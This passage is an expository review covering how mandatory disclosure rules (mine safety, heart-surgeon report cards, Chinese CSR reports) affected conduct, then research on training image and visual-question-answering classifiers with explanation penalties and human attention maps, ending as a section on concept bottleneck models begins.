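Investors know how managers will behave, so nobody is fooled on average in any of these cases. But the precision of the report still affects what managers choose. They provide too little safety when the report is very noisy and too much when it is perfect, since they are all trying to make their rock look good. The subject of the report matters too. If it covered only the number of ventilation fans, managers would have a reason to buy fans but no new reason to repair roofs.

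Kanodia and Sapra similarly conclude, in the case of accounting rules, that information can make share prices more accurate without improving companies' decisions. They contrast this with Holmström's (1979) result that any measurement containing new information about a manager's hidden actions makes contracts more efficient, however noisy it is. The results differ because a board designing a pay contract can choose how strongly pay responds to the measurement, whereas investors set a share price according to what they believe, and nobody adjusts how strongly the price responds in order to produce good decisions.

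The mine-safety rule did not change the precision of the records, which anyone could already look up. If only a fraction $q$ of the market reads them, the price responds by $q(m+g)\beta$. In the third row of the table, raising $q$ from 0.2 to 0.5 would increase the amount of safety beyond $t$ from 1.2 to 3.

### Report cards for heart surgeons

In December 1990 New York State began to publish each hospital's death rate for bypass surgery, which routes blood around blocked arteries in the heart. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published both hospital and surgeon rates that November. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, so that hospitals would not look bad for taking difficult cases. Several researchers then found that deaths after bypass surgery had fallen in New York, and credited the published rates.

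The adjustment could use only what was in the states' records, but a surgeon who examines a patient knows more. Suppose 100 patients look identical in the records, but the surgeon can tell that 80 have a 2% risk of dying and 20 have a 10% risk. On average, 3.6 of the 100 will die. If the surgeon declines ten of the riskier patients and takes ten more of the safer ones, the average falls to 2.8, though the surgeon is no more skilful. The ten who go without surgery may have needed it most.

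Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, add that surgeons have reasons to avoid very ill patients even when the risk adjustment is right on average. Results vary more among such patients, and a few unlucky deaths can ruin a reputation. Weaker surgeons also have reason to take easy cases, where their results look most like those of good surgeons. In an earlier survey the paper cites, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

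Dranove and colleagues also followed 1.77 million elderly Americans who entered hospital with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, because a study of bypass patients alone can't detect the harm to people who never had the operation. Hospitals have little choice about whom they admit in such an emergency. The researchers compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with trends in other states, and used patients' hospital use in the previous year to measure how ill they were.

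By that measure, bypass patients in the two states became about 4–5% less ill relative to those elsewhere, while heart-attack patients did not become less ill. A heart-attack patient's chance of having a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from an average of 13.1%. All of the increase was among patients who had not been in hospital the year before. The sicker patients did not have more bypasses, and they had fewer angioplasties, a less invasive way to open an artery.

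Deaths within a year of bypass surgery fell by about one percentage point, consistent with the earlier favourable results. Among all heart-attack patients, deaths rose by about 0.45 points, but this estimate was only marginally significant. Readmissions for heart failure fell slightly among healthier patients. The change among sicker patients was about 2.3 points worse, which is large compared with the overall readmission rate of 9.4%. Repeat heart attacks also became more common among sicker patients. When the researchers used only three neighbouring states for comparison, the harm to sicker patients remained, but the increase in hospital spending was no longer statistically significant.

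The report cards thus had a harmful real effect while the published figure improved. They also did some good, because the sickest heart-attack patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals, which probably offered better care. The data cover at most the first four years, and Dranove and colleagues point out that in the long run weak surgeons might give up bypass surgery and others might invest in their skills.

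### China's reports on social responsibility

In 2008 China began to require companies in two share indices, one in Shanghai and one in Shenzhen, to report on their social responsibility, including their pollution and treatment of staff. The rule did not require them to spend money on either. Chen, Hung and Wang (2018), in *The effect of mandatory CSR disclosure on firm profitability and social externalities*, compared these companies with others before and after the rule.

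The reporting companies became less profitable as their sales fell and their costs rose, according to HKUST's *CSR When Companies Pay and Society Benefits* (2019). The researchers interpret this as a sign that the companies had closed some plants and spent more on pollution control and staff. From 2006 to 2011, industrial wastewater fell by 28% and sulphur dioxide by 24% in the cities with the highest proportion of affected companies, the largest reductions among the cities studied.

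Profit fell mainly at state-owned companies, while pollution fell mainly at the others. Companies under greater government control spent more on social responsibility, especially on staff protection and public relations. Chen and colleagues suggest that managers at these companies were partly seeking political credit, which made the spending less efficient.

The pollution figures are for whole cities, so they include factories the rule didn't cover. China's national plan for 2006–2010 also set targets for cutting sulphur dioxide, and cities with many large listed companies may have been under more pressure to meet them. The evidence that the reporting companies changed their operations is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much cleaner they made the air.

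### When disclosure improves conduct

| Rule | Who produced the published record | What it contained | Freedom to choose cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| American mines | Mostly government inspectors | Violations, fines and deaths | Little, as inspectors visit every mine |
| Heart surgery | State agencies | Deaths after an operation | Wide, as surgeons can decline patients |
| Chinese companies | The companies themselves | Accounts of their activities | Wide, as companies write the accounts |

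Deaths are hard to misreport, but an independent record of them was not enough to protect heart patients, because surgeons could lower the death rate by changing whom they treated. A mining company has fewer such options. It could sell a dangerous mine to an owner who does not file with the SEC, an exemption Woody criticizes, but selling a mine is a much bigger step than declining a patient.

Dranove and colleagues have some direct evidence that the choice of cases matters. California and Wisconsin published death rates by illness instead of by operation, so a hospital could not improve its figure just by declining to operate. They found no robust sign that these report cards changed who had surgery, and readmissions for heart failure fell by 0.6 percentage points relative to other states. This only weakly supports the design, because those report cards used cruder data and may have had little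 influence on doctors.

The Chinese case suggests that even reports companies write about themselves can change their conduct if someone is prepared to act on them. Government agencies and campaigners could use the reports to put pressure on companies, and a polluting factory is hard to hide from a local inspector. But companies could also respond with public relations, and some apparently did.

The cases suggest that disclosure improves conduct when its readers can reward or punish the organization and when better conduct is the easiest way to get a better report. This inference rests on a few rules that differ in many other ways. Leuz and Wysocki (2015), in *The Economics of Disclosure and Financial Reporting Regulation*, concluded that evidence on the causal effects of such rules was "still relatively rare". Researchers struggle to find comparable companies that a rule did not affect,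 and to separate a change in reporting from a change in the business. The mine-safety and Chinese studies, published later, provide some of the missing evidence.

In *The Effects of Financial Reporting and Disclosure on Corporate Investment*, Roychowdhury, Shroff and Verdi (2019) found that even convincing effects can have several explanations in most of the work they reviewed. One possible explanation is that disclosure rules make companies collect and study information they would otherwise have neglected. Kanodia and Sapra's theory leaves this out because it assumes that managers already know what they disclose. It could have happened in mining, where a chief executive who had to certify a report listing every mine's violations may have been reading about them for the first time.

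## Penalties on a classifier's input gradients

Inspecting an image classifier's explanations doesn't change how it behaves, so developers who want to use them to make it rely on the right evidence must include them in the training loss. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) introduced the version of this method that later work builds on. It penalizes the input gradient, one of the simplest explanations of a network's output.

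### The loss and its mask

An input gradient is a list of slopes, one for each input feature. Each slope measures how fast the output changes when that feature alone changes slightly. If brightening one pixel by 0.01 raises the probability of "7" from 0.70 to 0.72, the slope for that pixel is 2.

Calculating all the input gradients takes about as much computation as making one prediction. For images of digits, Ross and colleagues calculated them in 0.000045 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for LIME, which repeatedly hides pieces of the image and records how the prediction changes. This speed matters because training needs new explanations at every step.

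Someone first has to mark the features that the network should ignore. The marks form a mask $A$, in which $A_{nd}$ is 1 if feature $d$ of example $n$ is forbidden and 0 otherwise. The full loss is

$$L = -\sum_n \log q_{n,c_n} + \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d} A_{nd}\, g_{nd}^2 + \lambda_2 \lVert\theta\rVert^2, \qquad g_{nd} = \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log q_{nk}.$$

$q_{nk}$ is the probability the network gives to class $k$ for example $n$, $c_n$ is the correct class, and $g_{nd}$ is the slope for feature $d$. The first term is small when the network gives the correct classes high probabilities. The second adds up the squared slopes of only the forbidden features. The third keeps the parameters $\theta$ small, which makes the output vary more smoothly.

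The second term uses logarithms of the probabilities, which worked best in practice. A two-class example suggests why. Let $p$ be the probability of one class and $s$ the slope of the raw score that the network converts into $p$. The slope of $p$ is $p(1-p)s$, while the slope of $\log p + \log(1-p)$ is $(1-2p)s$. At $p = 0.99$, the slopes are $0.0099s$ and $-0.98s$. A penalty on the slope of $p$ would almost vanish once the network was confident, even if a forbidden feature caused that confidence. In a talk on the method, Ross and colleagues described the summed logarithms as a "distance from total uncertainty".

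The penalty shrinks the gradients for features the network should not use, but it has no term to enlarge the others. Even a feature the network should use can have a small gradient when the prediction is confident, and nobody knows in advance how large that gradient should be.

Developers can't choose $\lambda_1$ in the usual way, by checking accuracy on images held back from training, because those images contain the same misleading pattern. Ross and colleagues recommend making the first two terms similar in size, which in most of their experiments meant a $\lambda_1$ of 1,000. With a much larger weight, the answers have little effect on training, and the network does no better than guessing.

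### Two rules for the same pictures

Ross and colleagues generated images of five by five pixels in four colours to test whether the penalty could change which rule a network used. In class 1, the four corner pixels all had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In class 2, neither was true. A network could therefore classify every image correctly from either the corners or the top row.

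Without a penalty, the network learned the corner rule every time. When the researchers penalized reliance on the corners, it learned the top-row rule, and with weaker penalties it used a mixture of the two rules. The switch required about 1,000 marked images, or 5% of the dataset, but 50 were enough if every training step included some of them.

They also found the second rule without human annotations. They trained one network, marked the pixels where its input gradients were largest, and trained a second network with a penalty on its gradients at those pixels. A third network, penalized at both sets of pixels, did no better than chance.

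The researchers identified each rule from the gradients, which the penalty also scores. The gradients alone therefore can't show whether the penalty changed the rule a network used or only its explanation. The third network's low accuracy suggests that it had stopped using the corners, since a network that still used them should have scored well. But the third network's penalty was a thousand times heavier than usual, and Ross and colleagues warn that this may have distorted the accuracy figure.

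The amount of training data needed is better evidence. Four corners can match in only 4 ways, whereas three top-row pixels can differ in 24, so the corner rule is probably easier to learn. Forbidding the corners lowered accuracy when there were few training images, as expected if the network had stopped using the easier rule. Forbidding everything except the corners let the network reach 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 when it had no marks.

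### Digits with a giveaway

The decoy-digit experiment provides a cleaner test. Ross and colleagues added a grey four-by-four-pixel square to a random corner of each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In the training images, the square's shade was $255 - 25y$ for the digit $y$, so every 3 had a square of shade 180 and every 7 had one of shade 80. In the test images, the shade was random.

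A network trained and tested on the original digits scored 96%. A network trained on the images with squares scored 99.6% on its training images but 55% on the test images. When the researchers penalized the input gradients inside the squares, test accuracy matched the first network's.

This effect is real and intended. The shade in the test images carries no information about the digit, so a network that still relied on it would have kept making mistakes, whatever its gradients looked like. Friedrich's later replication supports this conclusion.

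In a second experiment, the researchers joined a table of iris flower measurements to a table of breast tumour measurements, so that either set could predict the label. Accuracy was 92% with both sets and 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data. After they penalized the classifier's input gradients for the flower measurements, accuracy was almost the same with and without those measurements.

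Ross concluded that such penalties change "why our model makes predictions". That is right for these experiments, but other networks with small input gradients on the forbidden features may still use those features.

### What a flat slope leaves open

In the decoy training images, the square's shade never changes independently of the digit. No image shows a 7 with the shade used for 3s, so the labels specify the output for a 7 with shade 80 but not for the same 7 with shade 180. The penalty supplies some of this missing information, but it constrains only the slope of the output at each training image. That slope describes the effect of a tiny change in shade, and the shade changes much more in the test images.

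*The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) gives other evidence that fitting the labels does not determine a classifier's input gradients. Natural images occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel combinations. Under standard training, gradients become less aligned with that surface as the network fits its labels more closely. Researchers have also altered models' explanations while leaving the predictions nearly the same.

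Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a one-variable function to show how a gradient can miss a feature that matters:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x).$$

The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, even though the output depends only on $x$. Integrated gradients addresses this by averaging the slope along the path from a baseline to the input and multiplying by the distance between them. From 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for half the path and 0 for the rest, so the attribution is $0.5 \times 2 = 1$, which equals the rise in output.

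The same thing can happen at every training image at once. Rescale the shade of the decoy square so that the digit 3 has $x = 3$, the digit 7 has $x = 7$, and so on. Now take

$$f(x) = x - \frac{\sin 2\pi x}{2\pi}, \qquad f'(x) = 1 - \cos 2\pi x.$$

At every whole number the sine is zero, so the function outputs the correct digit. The slope is also zero there, so a penalty on it would be zero even though the function takes its answer entirely from the square. The function is shaped like a staircase, flat at every training image and steep in between.

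The networks that Ross and colleagues trained evidently did not end up like this. They could reduce the first term of the loss by using the pen strokes instead, and the penalty on large parameters probably discourages a staircase, which needs a bend for every digit.

Heo and colleagues did produce the problem in a small network. They trained it to classify points on a plane, using a gradient penalty to discourage it from relying on the vertical coordinate. Without a penalty on parameter size, the boundary between the classes was almost vertical at every training point, as the gradient penalty required. But it curved between the points, so the vertical coordinate still affected the classification. A strong penalty on parameter size straightened the boundary.

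They also proved a related result for Gaussian processes, a way of fitting curves in which the user sets how quickly the curves are likely to vary. Even if the slope for the forbidden feature is zero at every training point, shifting that feature by $\delta$ can still change the output, and their lower bound on the change is proportional to $\delta$ and to how quickly the curves vary. The gradient penalty therefore works across the whole input space only if the curves are very smooth.

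Smoothing a classifier also weakens its response to legitimate features. Heo and colleagues measured this on a harder decoy dataset, in which each image had a digit in one half and a decoy that gave away the label in the other, with the halves swapped at random. After training with the gradient penalty, the typical slope on the decoy half was only 0.0023, but the slope on the digit half had also shrunk, and the decoy slope was still about a quarter of the digit slope. Test accuracy was only 72.5%.

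### What later methods changed

Some researchers kept the form of the loss but replaced the gradient with another explanation. *Right for Better Reasons* constrains influence functions, which estimate how individual training examples affect a prediction, on the grounds that input gradients only approximate the decision boundary.

*Shapley Explanation Networks* (Wang, Wang and Inouye, 2021) uses Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over all combinations of the other features. Calculating them exactly normally takes time that grows exponentially with the number of features, so Wang and colleagues built networks from small modules that each handle a few features, and made the attributions a step in the calculation. The network adds up the attributions to get its output, so a penalty on them acts directly on numbers the network uses. In the deeper versions, the attributions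 are not guaranteed to be exact Shapley values.

During training, Heo and colleagues searched for changes to the forbidden pixels that would spoil the prediction, and penalized the network for the resulting errors. This tests larger changes than an input gradient does, but it becomes difficult when there are many forbidden pixels. In a linear example with random changes, $D$ forbidden features each reveal the answer and one legitimate feature is noisy. The legitimate feature receives a weight of $K/(K+D)$, where $K$ is its precision. With $K = 10$, the weight is 1/2 when there are 10 forbidden features and 1/100 when there are 990.

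Combining altered pixels with the gradient penalty worked much better than using either alone. On the harder decoy digits, each method alone scored about 70%, and the combination scored 96.9%.

Ghitu and colleagues' neighbourhood penalty uses the gradient's largest value in a region around each training image. A wide enough region would include the steep parts of the staircase, where the slope reaches 2 halfway between neighbouring shades. Finding the largest value exactly is impractical, so they tried random sampling, a directed search, and a calculated upper bound that holds throughout the region. The upper bound did best on the decoy digits.

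| Decoy-digit study | No penalty | Gradient penalty | Best later method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heo and colleagues, average accuracy | 15.1% | 72.5% | 96.9% |
| Heo and colleagues, worst digit | 10.5% | 46.2% | 95.8% |
| Ghitu and colleagues, average accuracy | 63.9% | 92.2% | 97.0% |
| Ghitu and colleagues, worst digit | 22.4% | 85.4% | 94.7% |

The two studies used different decoys, so results can only be compared within each study. In both studies, the later method improved results for the worst digit more than it improved the average.

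The gradient penalty had mixed results on skin-lesion photographs. About half the non-cancerous images in the ISIC collection include a coloured patch, which a network can use as a sign that a lesion is harmless. In Heo and colleagues' tests, the penalty raised accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1%, but accuracy on cancerous lesions fell from 79.6% to 63.2%, which is a bad trade-off for a screening tool. Adding altered pixels brought the two figures to 69.6% and 70.4%.

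Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, also tested the penalty on images of skin lesions. It halved their score for how much the gradients highlighted the patches, from 33.2% to 16.6%, while test accuracy barely changed, from 88.4% to 88.1%. A penalty on a coarser heat map cut that map's score from 35.2% to 0.9% and left accuracy at 88.4%. Overall accuracy can't show whether the networks kept using the patches or whether the patches had affected few of the test answers in the first place.

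### Explanation penalties in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the method, but they now test more carefully whether it changes a network's decisions. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured patch, a background that tended to go with the label, or a colour cast over the whole image. They compared penalising attributions with training on altered images, such as images showing only the clothing.

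Penalizing attributions made the explanations look better, raising the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but it raised accuracy on images with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. Training on altered images raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points. The gains were clearest where the shortcut was easy to separate from the clothing. Neither approach reliably made the explanations more faithful.

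The 1.6 points may even overstate the benefit, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose each method's weight using accuracy on images with random shortcuts, which was also the measure they reported. However, their task left less for a penalty to correct. In the original decoy digits, the shade always indicated the label, whereas the strongest shortcut in their task matched the label in 95% of training images. Training on the other 5% already encouraged some use of the clothing.

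Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, moved the penalty from pixels to activations, the numbers a network calculates on the way to its output. Their simplest version adds

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[(\nabla s(z)\cdot v)^2\big]$$

to the loss, where $z$ is the list of activations, $s(z)$ the output score and $v$ the direction in which the activations change when an unwanted concept changes. It is the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues with a direction in place of the mask.

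One test of these penalties used photographs of birds in which every land bird appeared on land and every waterbird on water. Standard training gave 51.6% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. The penalties raised this to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the version. Similar penalties made language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters less sycophantic (less inclined to agree with users regardless of the facts) while preserving their general abilities.

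In the bird experiment, Fel and colleagues found the direction $v$ using 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds, and nobody had to outline the birds. The 2,066 training images did not include such pairs, in which the bird stays the same and only the background changes.

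## Human attention maps in visual question answering

Ross and colleagues marked the features a network should ignore. Researchers in visual question answering have instead tried to train networks to be sensitive to the parts of an image that people look at. In this task a network receives a photograph and a question, such as "What color are the bananas?", and chooses an answer from a list of a thousand or more.

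The network can often guess the answer from the question alone. *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Wu and Mooney, 2019) notes that about 40% of the questions beginning "what sport" have the answer "tennis". If the test questions follow the same pattern as the training questions, a network can score well without using the image much.

### A test that punishes guessing

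In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) rearranged existing questions to expose this habit. They grouped questions with the same opening words and the same answer, so "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" share a group if both answers are "white". They then put each group entirely in either the training set or the test set. VQA-CPv2, the version later researchers used most, has about 438,000 training questions and 220,000 test questions. The model that won a 2016 competition scored 59.7% on the original arrangement and 36.3% on the new one.

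### HINT and SCR

In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) recorded where people look to answer a question about a photograph. The photograph was blurred, and people sharpened the regions they needed by rubbing them with the mouse. In *Taking a HINT*, Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) used the resulting attention maps, which cover about 6% of the questions, to adjust a network that had already learned the task. They called the method Human Importance-aware Network Tuning (HINT).

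The network first detects objects and represents each one as a list of numbers. HINT gives every object a human score, $E_{\text{in}}/(E_{\text{in}}+E_{\text{out}})$, where the two $E$s are the map's average intensity inside and outside the object's box. It also gives every object a network score $\alpha$, which is an input gradient: the slope of the correct answer's score, summed over the numbers that represent the object. The loss penalizes pairs of objects that the two scores rank differently:

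$$L = \sum_{\text{misordered pairs}} |\alpha_{r'} - \alpha_r| + \lambda L_{\text{answers}}.$$

Suppose people rank a banana above a table and the table above a shirt, while the network's scores for the three are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. Only the banana and the table are in the wrong order, so the first term is 0.3.

HINT raised accuracy on VQA-CPv2 from 39.5% to 46.7%. Applying the same loss to the network's attention weights instead of its gradients left accuracy at 39.4%. Attention weights set how much each object contributes to a pooled summary of the image, but Selvaraju and colleagues argue that later layers can ignore the objects with high weights. When the researchers hid objects one at a time, the effect on the answer had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradients but only 0.10 with the attention weights.

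Wu and Mooney noticed that a network can be sensitive to the right object and still give the wrong answer. Asked what a man is eating, their network answered "hot dog", a common answer in training, although the object that most influenced this answer was a banana. Their method, Self-Critical Reasoning (SCR), makes the correct answer more sensitive to an important object $v^*$ and then adds the penalty

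$$\sum_{a} w(a)\,\big[S(a, v^*) - S(a^*, v^*)\big],$$

where $a^*$ is the correct answer, $S$ is an answer's sensitivity to the object, and the sum covers up to five wrong answers that the network prefers to the correct one. The weight $w(a)$ is small for near-synonyms such as "cow" and "cattle".

SCR reached 49.5% when Wu and Mooney identified the important objects from human-written explanations. It reached 48.5% when they instead used the objects named in the question or answer, so most of the gain did not require human explanations.

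### The same gain from random maps

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested whether the gains came from looking at the right regions. They trained the same kind of network with HINT, using human attention maps, and with SCR, using written explanations. Then they replaced the human importance scores with misleading ones. In the "irrelevant" version, an object with a human score of 0.9 received 0.1. In the random versions, every object received a random score, which either stayed fixed or changed on each pass through the data. The table shows average accuracy over five runs.

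| Importance scores | HINT, test | SCR, test | HINT, training | SCR, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 40.1% | 40.1% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% | 73.9% | 75.9% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% | 71.2% | 75.7% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% | 72.0% | 70.0% |
| Random, changing | 48.1% | 49.2% | 71.9% | 69.6% |

The choice of scores changed test accuracy by at most 0.2 points, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The networks also tended to get the same questions right. HINT with human maps and HINT with random maps were both right or both wrong on about 91% of the test questions. For the baseline and HINT with human maps, the figure was 84%.

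The fall in training accuracy suggests another explanation. On VQA-CPv2, a network that partly forgets which answers were common in training will do worse on the training questions and better on the test. Shrestha and colleagues therefore tried a penalty that uses no maps or gradients. It trains the network to give every possible answer a score of zero, alongside the usual training to answer correctly:

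$$L = \text{BCE}(P, A) + \lambda\,\text{BCE}(P, 0),$$

where $P$ is the list of scores, $A$ the correct scores, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) a standard measure of the mismatch between two such lists. The new term pushes hardest on the answers with the highest scores, so it should weaken the network's favourites most. Applied to a fixed 1% of the training questions, it reached 48.9% on the test.

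Accuracy by type of answer shows where the gains came from.

| Training | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 41.1% | 12.0% | 47.2% |
| HINT, human | 65.2% | 13.8% | 47.5% |
| HINT, random fixed | 66.9% | 13.8% | 46.9% |
| SCR, human | 70.3% | 11.5% | 48.0% |
| SCR, random fixed | 74.7% | 12.2% | 45.1% |
| Zero-score penalty | 69.8% | 11.3% | 47.8% |

Nearly all the improvement was on yes/no questions. "No" was the more common answer in training and "yes" in the test, so a network could improve just by answering "no" less often. Accuracy on counting questions, which depend heavily on finding the right objects, hardly improved. On the "other" questions, SCR did 2.9 points better with human explanations than with random scores, but the zero-score penalty did almost as well.

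*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle, Shrestha, Kanan and colleagues, 2020) showed how easy the yes/no questions are to exploit. A program that never uses the image scored 83% on them by guessing at random, with a bias towards answers that were rare in training for questions with the same opening words.

On the original arrangement of the questions, where the common answers are the same in the training and test sets, both methods reduced accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. Selvaraju and colleagues had reported a small gain on this arrangement. Shrestha and colleagues also found a small gain when they fine-tuned on all the training questions, but accuracy fell when they used only the questions with maps, as they had in the VQA-CPv2 experiments.

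### Better explanations without credit for the score

The human maps made the network's explanations look more human. The rank correlation between the network's sensitivities and the human scores was 0.01 for the baseline and 0.10 for HINT with human maps. With random maps it was about 0.05, and with irrelevant ones it was slightly below zero. Yet all the HINT networks had the same test accuracy. If the closer match had caused the eight-point gain, the networks trained with random or irrelevant maps should have gained less.

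HINT therefore improved both the explanations and the answers, but not in the intended way, because the better answers did not depend on the better explanations. A developer who saw the heat maps and the test score improve together could easily have concluded that one caused the other, and only the results with substituted maps show otherwise.

Shrestha and colleagues also checked how many correct answers were properly grounded, meaning that the region with the most influence on the answer was among the three most relevant to people. Only 29.8% of HINT's correct answers and 19.8% of SCR's met this standard, though both methods did better with human guidance than with the substitutes. These figures are approximate because they rely on input gradients, which can miss features that matter.

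The experiment leaves open whether a network gains from using the right regions. HINT barely brought the network's sensitivities into line with the maps, with a correlation of only 0.10, so the experiment did not test the benefits of a close match.

Teney and colleagues raise a separate problem with the original studies. The questions with human attention maps have answer frequencies closer to those of the test set, so extra training on them might help regardless of the maps. This difference can't be the whole explanation, since the zero-score penalty also worked when Shrestha and colleagues applied it to all the training questions.

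### Chest X-rays

*Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) found a similar gap between explanations and performance in medical images. In one task, networks had to detect enlarged hearts in X-rays from two imaging centres, and 90% of the sick patients came from one centre in training but from the other in the test. In a second task, networks had to detect pneumonia, and the misleading clue was whether the X-rays had passed through the patient from front to back or back to front.

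The researchers used masks to mark the relevant part of each image and compared several ways of making a network ignore the rest. The table reports performance as AUC, the chance that a network gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5. Overlap measures how closely the most highlighted pixels match the mask, on a scale from 0 to 1.

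| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Pixels outside the mask shuffled | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Penalty on changes in activations (ActDiff) | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Penalty on gradients outside the mask (GradMask) | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

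ActDiff penalizes differences between the network's activations for an image and for the same image with the pixels outside the mask shuffled. On pneumonia, it produced the best AUC, although its heat maps overlapped with the masks slightly less than the ordinary network's did. GradMask produced the best heat maps, but its predictions were no better than guessing. On enlarged hearts, both methods improved the AUC and the overlap, but shuffling the pixels alone produced the highest AUC without improving the overlap.

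The two measures did rise together on artificial images, in which the network had to count crosses and the misleading clue was a small box in a corner. A mask can separate the box from the crosses, but the angle of an X-ray alters the whole picture, including the lungs, so a network can focus on the right region and still use the wrong information. Viviano and colleagues caution that their samples were small and their training and test data differed greatly, and that other settings might show a closer relationship.

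### The reply from VisFIS

Ying and colleagues accepted the criticism of HINT and SCR but argued that human maps can help if the training makes better use of them. Their method, VisFIS, adds four objectives to the usual training on answers:

- Sufficiency: the network should answer correctly when it receives only the important objects.
- Uncertainty: it should spread its probability evenly over the answers when it receives only unimportant objects.
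- Invariance: its attributions for unimportant objects should be close to zero.
- Alignment: its attributions should resemble the human map.

The sufficiency and uncertainty objectives train the network's response to images with parts hidden, rather than scoring an explanation, so a network can't satisfy them just by changing its gradients.

| Dataset | Familiar questions, no maps | Familiar, VisFIS | Shifted questions, no maps | Shifted, VisFIS | Shifted, VisFIS with random maps |
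|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-XAI (computer-generated scenes) | 71.4% | 72.8% | 36.8% | 43.8% | 33.3% |
| GQA (photographs, generated questions) | 51.8% | 54.8% | 31.8% | 34.9% | 29.9% |
| VQA-HAT (photographs, human attention maps) | 37.5% | 38.8% | 28.8% | 31.2% | 27.5% |

VisFIS improved accuracy both on familiar questions and on those with shifted answer frequencies. Shrestha and colleagues had argued that a properly grounded network should improve on both, but neither HINT nor SCR did in their tests. VisFIS did worse with random maps than with no maps, probably because the sufficiency objective then trains the network to answer from objects that don't contain the evidence.

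Part of the gain did not depend on human maps. Hiding random objects during training raised accuracy on the shifted CLEVR-XAI questions to 39.1%, so the human information accounts for the remaining 4.7 points. The HINT and SCR losses did not significantly beat the best training without human maps on any of the three datasets. For VQA-HAT, Ying and colleagues left out yes/no and counting questions, so a network could not raise its accuracy by answering "no" less often.

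Of the four objectives, alignment raised accuracy the most when used alone, to 41.6% on the shifted CLEVR-XAI questions. It also raised the rank correlation between the network's explanations and the human maps from 0.29 to 0.37. Training with all four objectives gave the highest accuracy but a correlation of only 0.23, lower than training without any maps. Across the CLEVR-XAI networks, average plausibility was only weakly related to accuracy.

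Ying and colleagues explain this with their finding that plausible explanations accompany correct answers only when the explanations are also faithful. They suggest that VisFIS works by making faithful explanations more plausible, which means the network uses the evidence a person would use. This fits their results, but they acknowledge that the correlation may not be causal.

### Missing objects and weak tests

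Later research found that the human maps often pointed to evidence that the networks never received. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, checked the output of the object detector that gives a network its view of the image. That output contained all the objects and properties needed to answer only about 30% of the GQA training questions. If the detector mistakes a cow for a horse, a map that highlights the cow trains the network to rely on a horse.

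Reich and Schultz added the missing information to the training data and tested the networks on shifted questions for which the detector had found everything relevant. With the original training data, HINT lowered accuracy on these questions by 1.1 points, while SCR raised it by 0.2 and VisFIS by 1.7. With the completed data, HINT raised accuracy by 1.6 points, SCR by 1.8 and VisFIS by 6.3, compared with a network trained on the same data without maps.

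The quality of the guidance now made a difference. Maps usually mark objects as relevant by location alone, which marked an average of 5.4 objects per question when only 2.6 were relevant. Requiring the object's name and properties to match as well raised VisFIS from 66.4% to 68.8%, though HINT and SCR gained less than a point. The benefits were inconsistent on VQA-HAT, which has sparser annotations and more questions that need common sense. HINT also reduced the accuracy of a more powerful network, LXMERT, even with the completed data.

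The tests were another weakness, because poorly grounded answers could still count as correct. *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich, Putze and Schultz, 2023) introduced a measure of grounding that changes which objects a network receives and checks whether its answer depends on the relevant ones. *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) applied this measure to VQA-CPv2, a test designed to penalise guessing. The type of network that HINT and SCR had started from answered 14% of the questions correctly with good grounding and 36% correctly without it.

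They built a stricter test by editing the objects in the network's input. For example, a cat might become a dog while the question stays the same, which changes the correct answer. The same type of network scored 16% on the edited questions, and only 4% of its answers were correct but not well grounded. Training on completed data raised its score to 64%, without human maps or a penalty on explanations. These networks received lists of object names and properties instead of ordinary image features, and both the completed data and the test came from editing those lists. The improvement may therefore be smaller for networks that work from photographs.

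## Concept bottleneck models that classify birds

A penalty on a heat map can improve the explanation without changing how the network reaches its answer. Researchers designed the concept bottleneck model to prevent this. Its explanation is a list of concept scores, and the network calculates its answer from those scores.

### How the model works

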